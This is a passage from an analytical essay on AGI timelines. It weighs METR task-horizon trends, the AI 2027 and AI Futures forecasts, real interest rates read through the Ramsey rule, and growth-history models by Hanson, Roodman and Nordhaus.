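Both models depend on a threshold that nobody can observe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure in March 2025 that forecasters could at least track: how long a task an AI can complete, counted in the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

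P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half.

The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the AI's working time, and an AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an AI with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

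METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for models' time horizon since 2019, with a possible acceleration to four months in 2024. The faster pace has continued, and METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

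Forecasters often extend this trend to one month of work, about 167 hours. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that AI research might start to speed up substantially around that point, and Sarma and colleagues advise planners to revise long timelines if AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6

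Reaching month-long tasks would take about 9.5 months, until around September 2027, if task length doubles every 3.6 months, or about 18 months, until the middle of 2028, if it doubles every seven. The Redwood post estimated that month-long tasks were four years away, but its estimate was for 80% reliability and used a doubling time of 170 days.

Which rate to use depends on why the trend sped up. The post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand very quickly while it used little of their compute. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending. The November report shows no slowdown yet. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, the rate the post had called temporary.

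The starting point is less certain than the rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks at the time were hard enough to challenge the model. In METR's January 2026 revision of the tasks, only five of the 31 longest had measured human times, and the rest were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift the date for month-long tasks by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower.

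The same analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR revised its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A doubling also may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the recent pace, because the best models were already past 30 minutes by March 2025.

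### What the tasks leave out

METR's main tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score most of them. Much ordinary work depends on knowing a company's code, customers and recent decisions. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, since an experienced employee would need less time. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Forecasting AGI from the software trend assumes that the slowest fields will catch up soon, or that automated researchers will find out how to make them catch up.

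Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, like METR's main tasks, so those tasks may overstate progress elsewhere. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR tried to test judgment by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a good experiment calls for similar judgment, so these results matter a great deal if the forecast depends on AI taking over research.

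Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the horizons that forecasters infer from general capability scores were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself, since real workplaces contain tasks that nobody could complete, which benchmark designers try to remove. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by only about five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening because horizons on real work are growing much more slowly. If so, the 3.6-month doubling time is wrong for forecasting AGI, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

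### The AI 2027 curve

The best-known use of METR's trend came in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. One of their methods extended the time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. They gave substantial weight to a curve that rises faster than an exponential, because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for all the later ones, however many there are, is limited:

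5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + ... = 5/0.1 = 50 months

On this curve the horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). The 50 months depend on the length of the first doubling and how quickly later doublings shrink, not on the current horizon. An AI limited to a few seconds of work would therefore reach superhuman coding almost as soon as one capable of an hour's work. Titotal also pointed out that the curve, run backward, did not match METR's earlier measurements, and that quite different curves fit such a short record about equally well.

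Eli Lifland, who had worked on the forecast, accepted some of the technical criticisms but defended the forecast's general shape. He argued that people can complete projects of almost any length given enough time, so an AI as good as people at every length would have an infinite horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential if such an AI is going to exist. This is a fair argument that the curve will eventually bend upward, but it doesn't support the assumptions that produced the early dates, which were that the bend had begun by 2025 and that each doubling should take 10% less time. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030 even when the model gave December 2028. In August 2026 he still thought the later date looked better.

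### The AI Futures Model

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced that method in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which combines METR's measurements with a feedback loop like Davidson's. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that the leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers.

The model's user supplies projections of training compute, experiment compute and the number of human researchers. Human and AI coders together write the software for experiments, but experiments also need chips, so a company with unlimited coders would still have to wait for results. The model multiplies the value of the experiments by "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which ones to run and learning from them. Better research produces better algorithms, which raise effective compute, and more effective compute makes AI better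 at both coding and research taste.

The model uses time horizons at one point. The forecaster decides how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and the model converts this into a level of effective compute. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo (2026) cut his requirement from three years of work at 80% reliability to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new doubling time of four months, down from 5.5. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both cited METR's revised tasks and new models that had kept to the faster trend.

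Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and possibly no finite horizon would be enough. By August 2026 the group preferred to start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which again gives mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for both methods.

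The largest revision came on November 10. Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define its arrival as the point where a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

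Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

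They responded partly with simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also looked at only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026, where the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. That date deserves less weight than the others because it comes from a small, extreme share of the model's runs, and because the authors say that the model was wrong and that they don't yet know why. Outsiders also can't check the main evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

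Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, initially endorsed METR's findings but later doubted the forecast that Lifland and colleagues drew from them. He thinks extra compute for experiments probably explains much of the acceleration. If so, progress would depend more on how fast companies can add chips and less on AI improving itself. He also argues that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, while skeptics mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at nearly everything. That step may require data from fields where experience is slow to collect. In the AI Futures Model, this step is another research milestone, so any sign of faster AI research moves its predicted date earlier.

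### What the models hold fixed

None of these models predicts a war, a ban or a collapse in funding. Davidson's users can lower the growth of spending, but they must choose when and by how much. GATE calculates investment using a planner that is not subject to panics, credit limits or elections. The AI Futures Model takes compute as a given series, which in August 2026 still dated from December 2025. In that model, growth in compute and research staff gradually slows, which the AI Futures Project told a reader makes its later dates more uncertain. A sudden stop in that growth would delay AGI more in these models than in a simple compute extrapolation, because less compute also means fewer experiments and later automation.

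The November forecast still assumes that nobody intervenes. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues urge AI companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, and governments to follow with an international agreement. The forecast's dates would no longer apply if this happened.

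## The case from financial markets: interest rates as a forecast

Chow and colleagues use long-term interest rates to forecast AGI. They assume that people who expect soon to be far richer, or dead, save less, which pushes those rates up. Unlike forecasts based on compute, their method doesn't require guessing how much compute AGI needs or how long a task an automated coder must be able to finish. They first made the argument in a forum post, then expanded it in November 2023 into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, which they have since revised and retitled, most recently in 2026.

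The argument concerns real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. Several governments sell bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. A bond's yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until it matures, so the yield on one of these bonds measures the real rate almost directly. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because the buyer then pays less for the same payments.

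### The Ramsey rule

Economists describe the link between saving, growth and interest rates with a formula called the Ramsey rule. Imagine someone deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for T years at a real rate r. With continuous compounding, lending returns exp(rT) dollars. The lender values those future dollars less than present ones for three reasons:

- People are impatient. If they discount the future at a rate ρ per year, they multiply the value of a dollar in year T by exp(−ρT).
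- They may not be alive. If humanity faces an extinction risk of δ per year, the chance of surviving to year T is exp(−δT).
- They will probably be richer. Suppose consumption grows at a rate g, and each 1% increase in consumption makes an extra dollar about θ% less valuable. By year T an extra dollar is worth only exp(−θgT) as much as it is today.

People adjust their saving until the last dollar they lend is worth exactly as much to them as the last dollar they spend. This means that

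exp((r − ρ − δ − θg)T) = 1

The exponent must be zero, which gives the rule:

r = ρ + δ + θg

Chow and colleagues include extinction risk in ρ and write θ as 1/σ. Here σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. Economists usually set σ between 0.2 and 2, which puts θ between 0.5 and 5.

If θ is 1, impatience is 1% a year and there is no extinction risk, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add one percentage point to either rate. No real rate in Chow and colleagues' data was above 5%.

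This version of the rule assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. If they don't, they save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate by ½θ²V, where V is the variance of growth. With θ equal to 1, a rise in the standard deviation of yearly growth from almost nothing to 14 percentage points would cancel the effect of one extra point of average growth. In a 2026 model of the AI investment boom, Wachter and Wachter expect long-term growth of about 7% a year, but with so much risk around it that the risk-free rate rises by only about half a point, rather than the roughly five points the simple rule would give.

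The rule can also fail if faster growth doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable. Chow and colleagues discuss two such cases. People may care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, or AI may create so many desirable new goods that even very rich people still want more money. In either case, only the risk of extinction would raise rates.

Unequal gains are a more practical problem. If AI enriches a small group in Silicon Valley, everyone else still has a reason to save, and workers who expect to lose their jobs have even more reason to. Chow and colleagues reply that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the people who expect to become very rich would largely determine the interest rate. This is reasonable if those people are already wealthy, but it doesn't settle the matter. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*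 (2026) presents a model in which AGI lowers rates despite much faster growth.

### How much a yield can reveal

A bond that pays $1 in 30 years and has a yield of y costs exp(−30y) dollars today. Suppose investors come to believe there is a 20% chance that this payment will be worthless to them, because they will be either dead or too rich to care. They will now pay only 80% of the old price, so the yield rises by

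−ln(0.8)/30 = 0.223/30 ≈ 0.0074

or about 0.74 percentage points. If the chance is 50%, the yield rises by about 2.3 points. It is only a slight exaggeration to treat the payment as worthless to someone who has become rich. After 15 years of 30% growth, people would consume 51 times as much as before, and with θ equal to 1 an extra dollar would be worth about 2% of what it had been.

| Chance that the payment is worthless by maturity | Rise in 10-year yield (points) | Rise in 30-year yield (points) |
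|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 16.1 | 5.4 |

The 30-year yield is therefore an imprecise indicator of when AI will arrive. A 20% chance of transformative AI would raise it by 0.74 points, which is less than it often moves for other reasons. The 30-year real rate in the United States averaged 0.7% in 2022, but it rose from below zero in March to 1.6% at the end of the year. The effect of AI on the yield also depends on the chance that it arrives at any time before the bond matures, so the rise is the same whether investors expect it in 2030 or 2050. To tell these dates apart, a forecaster has to compare bonds of different lengths. If investors expected transformative AI within ten years, the 10-year yield would rise about three times as much as the 30-year yield. If they expected it in 20 years, the 10-year yield would hardly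 move.

The argument is much stronger against very short timelines than against moderate ones. At the end of 2022 the 10-year real rate was also 1.6%. If investors had put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 50%, the rate without AI would have had to be about −5.3%, which is hard to believe. Cotra's revised 2022 timeline, which gives a 60% chance by 2050, is harder to rule out. That chance would add about three points to the 30-year yield, so the rate without AI would have been about −1.5%. That would be very low for the United States, but in autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues therefore put most weight on their claim that investors reject timelines of under ten years.

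### Do real rates follow expected growth?

The Ramsey rule is standard theory, but economists have struggled to find the predicted relationship in historical data. Chow and colleagues blame the way earlier studies measured real rates. Most subtracted an estimate of expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. They based that estimate on past inflation, so it can be badly wrong when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, for example, the latest American inflation rate was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the following year.

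The first test used inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, with data starting between 1985 and 1999. It compared the real yield at the end of each year with economic growth over the life of the bond, and found that higher yields came before faster growth. The relationship looks clear on a graph, but the points aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. A 10-year period starting in 2005 shares nine years with one starting in 2006, and the four economies tend to grow and slow down together.

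The second test used growth and inflation forecasts from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters in 89 countries about the next ten years. Chow and colleagues subtracted expected inflation from ordinary 10-year yields, adjusted for default risk, to get real rates, which they compared with expected growth. They also compared expected growth with yields on inflation-linked bonds from a smaller group of countries. Real rates tended to rise when forecasters raised their growth expectations, both from one survey to the next and over two or five years. An extra percentage point of expected growth went with a rise of 0.2 to 1 percentage point in the real rate, with an average of 0.53.

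If that average held for much larger changes, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates. That is half of what the rule gives when θ is 1, but the rise would still be obvious. Nobody can check whether the average would hold, because expected growth was nowhere near 30% in any country in the data. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. Growth expectations seem to affect real rates, but other factors usually matter more, so small changes in yields are hard to interpret.

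Neither test shows that expected growth causes higher rates, because a third factor, such as a government spending program, could raise both. Chow and colleagues planned a third test using patents. When a company announces a valuable new patent, its share price jumps, and a wave of such announcements should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to government budgets or central banks. If real rates then rise too, growth expectations are probably the cause. The introduction to the November 2023 draft mentions this test as supporting evidence, but the section for its result contains only the words "In progress". The abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, states that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates, but it cites the cross-country data for this and does not mention patents.

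The evidence on extinction is less direct, since investors have never had to price a known change in extinction risk. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals instead. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the assumption that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they don't show that investors respond the same way to a speculative danger that everyone shares.

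### Why share prices are harder to read

The share prices of AI companies and chipmakers are harder to interpret as a forecast than interest rates, because the two outcomes of transformative AI would move them in opposite directions. Rapid growth could make the companies enormously profitable, whereas extinction would make their shares worthless. An investor who thought both were likely might value the shares about as highly as someone who expected neither.

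Even if AI goes well, shareholders may not collect the profits. Chow and colleagues point out that a government could nationalize a company that had built technology this powerful, and that OpenAI at the time capped its investors' returns. The winning company might also not yet be publicly traded, and its success could leave the share prices of listed companies unchanged or even lower them.

Faster growth can also reduce share prices through interest rates. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the interest rate. If dividends start at D and grow at the same rate g as consumption forever, its price is D/(r − g). Ignoring risk and substituting the Ramsey rule for r gives

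price = D/(ρ + (θ − 1)g)

When θ is 1, growth disappears from the formula because higher dividends and heavier discounting cancel out. Faster growth lowers the price when θ is above 1 and raises it when θ is below 1. For example, with θ at 2 and ρ at 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 3% reduces the price from 33 times the dividend to 25 times. The November 2023 draft reverses the condition on θ in one sentence, though its numerical example agrees with the formula. Macroeconomists tend to use values of θ above 1 and finance researchers values below 1, so they disagree about whether faster growth raises or lowers the price. Real interest rates, however, rise with growth for any positive θ. Land and raw materials have similar problems to stocks, although both could become very valuable if AI made labor cheap and they remained scarce.

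### Real rates since 2023

Long-term real interest rates have risen a good deal since the original post. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds was 2.66% in April 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*). In August, the Treasury auctioned 30-year bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, which *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026) describes as the highest in nearly 25 years. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

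Both yields have therefore risen by roughly 1.3 to 1.4 points since the end of 2022. If AI caused the whole increase, it would imply that investors see about a 12% chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years and about a one-in-three chance of it arriving within 30. Investors' actual estimates could be higher, because other influences, such as aging populations, may have pulled rates down over the same period. But these figures are far below what many AI forecasters believe. A simple growth projection is even less dramatic. Chow and colleagues fitted a line to their four-country data, on which a 10-year real rate of 2.91% would predict growth of about 4% a year, though they warned against taking the line seriously.

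AI probably did not cause the whole increase, but economists have trouble explaining the rest. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes that occurred within a few days of relevant news. News about government deficits accounted for about 20% of the rise, while Federal Reserve meetings and major AI model releases accounted for none. They call the rise a puzzle and suggest looking for global causes, since rates have gone up in many countries. Asian exporters and oil producers may be buying fewer Western bonds, or lenders may want more compensation for risk after the post-pandemic inflation.

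A 2026 Reuters column offered a more immediate explanation for some of the recent increase, suggesting that bond investors were responding to larger AI spending plans and that oil-driven inflation added to the move. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that the rise in 10-year yields between February and September 2026 was mostly in real rates, so higher expected inflation can't account for most of it.

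Spending on AI can raise interest rates even if no one expects AGI. Companies that borrow tens of billions of dollars for data centers compete with other borrowers for the same savings, so lenders can charge more. A rate that rises for this reason reflects how much AI companies are investing now, and it is evidence about AGI only to the extent that those companies' plans are.

Halperin interpreted the level of interest rates in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, which he considered high for recent decades but within historical norms. He thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation had probably caused the increase since the pandemic, and that borrowing by AI companies had probably added to it. He still takes low rates as evidence against growth of 30% a year over the next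 5 or 10 years, and perhaps the next 20. But he called the method "a simple gut check" and said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5%. He finds a boom like that of the late 1990s entirely plausible and thinks a much greater acceleration is possible later.

This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the one in the 2023 post, which said that investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years. Growth of 5% would be extraordinary for the United States, yet Halperin's method could easily miss it.

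### Who would correct the price?

All of this assumes that people who know something about AI act on it in the bond market, and they may have little reason to. Suppose a few investors correctly see a 50% chance of transformative AI within 30 years, while everyone else sees no chance. The 30-year yield is then 2.3 points too low, and the bond costs twice what it should. These investors can borrow bonds, sell them and plan to buy them back at half the price.

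A sensible trader betting that yields will rise would care less about when AGI will arrive than about when other investors will start to expect it, because the profit depends on that timing. If they start to expect it in five years, while the economy is still fairly normal, the bet pays very well. If they do so only once AI is already transforming the economy, the trader gets paid just as money is losing its value, or has died and can't collect. While waiting, the trader loses money if anything lowers yields, and may have to give up the position before it pays off. If enough informed people decide the bet isn't worth making, bond prices can stay wrong for years.

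Chow and colleagues reply that people can benefit without waiting for AGI. Someone who expects rates to rise can borrow and spend now, while rates are low. They suggest that philanthropists could do this to fund AI safety research. Those who would rather make a profit can bet on rising rates. Chow and colleagues estimate that if investors are wrong about AI, at least $1 trillion is available in the US government bond market alone.

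The reply is right that a believer doesn't have to be rich after AGI to gain from acting on the belief. Money spent before AGI is useful whether the future brings abundance or extinction. But few people can borrow for 30 years at close to the government's rate, and lenders want collateral or a reliable income. A family that borrowed and spent heavily because it expected extinction would be in serious trouble if it was wrong. The $1 trillion is also the total for everyone, and an investor's share depends on how much capital they can put at risk. Someone with $1 million can't correct the price of 30-year bonds, however wrong it is.

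People who expect AGI soon can also find better investments than bets against government bonds. Shares in a successful AI company may rise tenfold while the world is still recognizable, and bets against bonds rarely return that much. In the interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin noted that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars because they believe another industrial revolution is close. Much of this money goes into companies and data centers, so it affects bond yields mainly through the demand for loans. The investors' beliefs are reflected more directly in the value of AI companies, which Chow and colleagues consider hard to interpret.

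Many owners of long-term bonds, such as pension funds and insurers, buy them to cover payments they have promised to make decades from now, rather than to act on a forecast. In September 2026 the Treasury sought to buy back up to $6 billion of long-term bonds and didn't receive enough offers. Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, speculates that the owners wouldn't sell because they needed the bonds to match their future obligations. A pension fund manager in that position might expect AGI by 2035 and keep the bonds anyway.

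Yields are still informative despite these objections. Ordinary lenders can help correct a price without making a daring trade, just by refusing to lend. If most wealthy people expected growth of 30% a year within a decade, many of them would stop locking up money for 30 years at 3%, and governments would have to offer more. Low yields are therefore good evidence that people who expect transformative AI soon do not hold most of the world's wealth. They are weaker evidence that transformative AI is not coming soon. Investors are usually good at judging companies because those who judge well make money and then have more to invest, but nobody has yet made a fortune by correctly predicting AGI.

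Low yields are stronger evidence against a gradual transformation than against the sudden one that many AI forecasters expect. If AI transforms the economy over 15 years, traders will see early signs in profits and wages and have plenty of time to bet on the rest and enjoy the proceeds. If AI goes from automating AI research to outperforming people at everything in a year or two, they may not have time to do so.

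## The case from economic data: growth, investment, productivity and jobs

A machine that can do most paid work should eventually change how much the economy produces, how many people have jobs and what share of income goes to workers. Some forecasters therefore look for signs of AGI in company accounts, payroll surveys and national statistics. Most economic statistics record what firms and workers have already done, whereas bond yields depend on what investors expect. This makes the statistics harder to dispute but slower to show a change.

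To use an economic series to forecast when AGI will arrive, a forecaster has to know whether the series moves before or after AI becomes capable. Investment moves first, because companies order chips before they have the models those chips will train. Revenue rises once customers find the models useful. Productivity and employment change later, after firms reorganize their work. Total output changes last, because a sector has to be large to affect the total much. An older group of forecasts uses no data on AI and extrapolates from past economic growth.

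### Forecasts from growth history

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides economic history into a few stages of steady growth, each far faster than the last. It uses 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. The economic historian Brad De Long derived most of the early estimates from population, since nearly everyone before modern times lived close to subsistence. In Hanson's preferred fit, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years. The industrial economy has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world has not reached that pace because the transition from farming is so gradual.

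Each new stage grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, if the growth of animal brains counts as the stage before hunting. Applied to a doubling time of 6.3 years, those ratios imply that the next economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson could say much less about when this would happen. If the industrial stage multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. When he refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right but put the midpoint of the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, he expected the change "within a century or so".

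The equations behind Hanson's forecast imply that the world economy would grow a little over 5% a year between 2000 and 2019. It actually grew about 3.7% a year, taking all 19 years to double.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate stages with one continuous acceleration. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, started from an equation in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

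growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people have more ideas and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BCE. Each time output doubles, the growth rate then rises by a factor of 2⁰·⁵⁵, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the total time for that one and all later ones is

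20 + 13.7 + 9.3 + 6.4 + ... = 20/(1 − 0.683) ≈ 63 years

Output therefore becomes infinite at a finite date, as the time horizon does on the *AI 2027* curve.

Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention could change the path of output. In the resulting model, the median date for infinite output was 2047, and the chance that output would never become infinite was about 10⁻⁶⁹. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance of 30% annual growth, the usual threshold for transformative AI, by 2043.

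Roodman didn't believe the projection of infinite output, which is physically impossible. It also conflicts with two centuries in which growth per person in the leading economies has hardly accelerated; in the United States it has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820. He took the result as a sign of instability. Output might rise enormously, most likely because of AI, or growth might destroy something it depends on and the economy might collapse. Roodman also thinks economists should be trying to explain steady growth rather than acceleration. Their models produce steady growth only if they assume that some input grows at a fixed rate, but growth easily accelerates once every input can respond to output.

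The argument is interesting as theory, but the date deserves little weight. Without the shocks, an economy that becomes infinite in t years must currently be growing at 1/(B × t). To become infinite in 2047, the economy of 2019 would have had to be growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, nearly double the actual rate. The date also depends heavily on the data. Hanson fitted the same kind of curve and got 2004. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and got Friday, November 13, 2026, which has now passed.

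Von Foerster's curve failed because families in richer countries began having fewer children. For most of history, higher output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas and so more output. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the end of this feedback to explain how growth could accelerate for 10,000 years and then hold steady for 150. AI that could replace workers and researchers might restore the feedback, since a richer economy could build more of it. Long-run history therefore supports the claim that AGI would speed up growth, but it provides almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

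Growth can also look as if it is slowing. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. They found strong evidence that productivity rises by similar amounts each year instead of similar percentages, so its growth rate gradually falls. Their data come from modern economies, while Roodman's go back to the beginnings of farming, and neither period is obviously the right guide to an economy with AGI.

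### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2017) looked for early signs of explosive growth instead of extrapolating to it. He defined the singularity as the point where growth passes 20% a year, and asked what would have to be true of an economy before rapidly improving computers could raise its growth to that rate.

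His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, firms shift toward computers as computers get cheaper, and the fastest-improving input becomes a growing share of production. Computers then help produce more computers, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, the input that isn't improving becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually stop mattering. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25, held labor constant and let the productivity of capital grow 10% a year. Growth took about 70 years to explode. Wages exploded too, even though workers' share of income shrank toward zero.

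He first tested whether people spend a rising share of their money on whatever is getting cheaper fastest, which would make total consumption grow faster. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, he found a slight tendency in the opposite direction, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then ran six tests on production. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) repeats three of them with current data, adds other series, and rates how strongly each one indicates a transformation.

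| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result in 2017 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Negative: peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
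| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative: the ratio was slowly falling | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive, but more than 100 years from dominance | Mild evidence in two series, strong in one |
| Hidden productivity gains in industries that use information technology | Negative: no broad speedup | Dropped for lack of regular data |

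Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He got dates of a century or more by extending slow trends in a straight line, which is an odd way to forecast a process defined by acceleration. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would reach 80%, the level at which growth took off in his simulation, in about 2100. If AGI arrived in 2030, the share would no longer follow that trend.

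Stanford Digital Economy Lab also has a good reason for dropping the ratio of capital to output. The ratio would fall during a singularity if machines became able to produce far more per dollar of equipment, yet Nordhaus counted its fall as evidence against one. The elasticity test has a similar problem, because an elasticity near 1 in past data would not rule out a later explosion in growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which growth explodes even though capital and labor are poor substitutes today. In that economy, using machines generates data, which makes the machines better at more tasks and so makes it worth building more of them.

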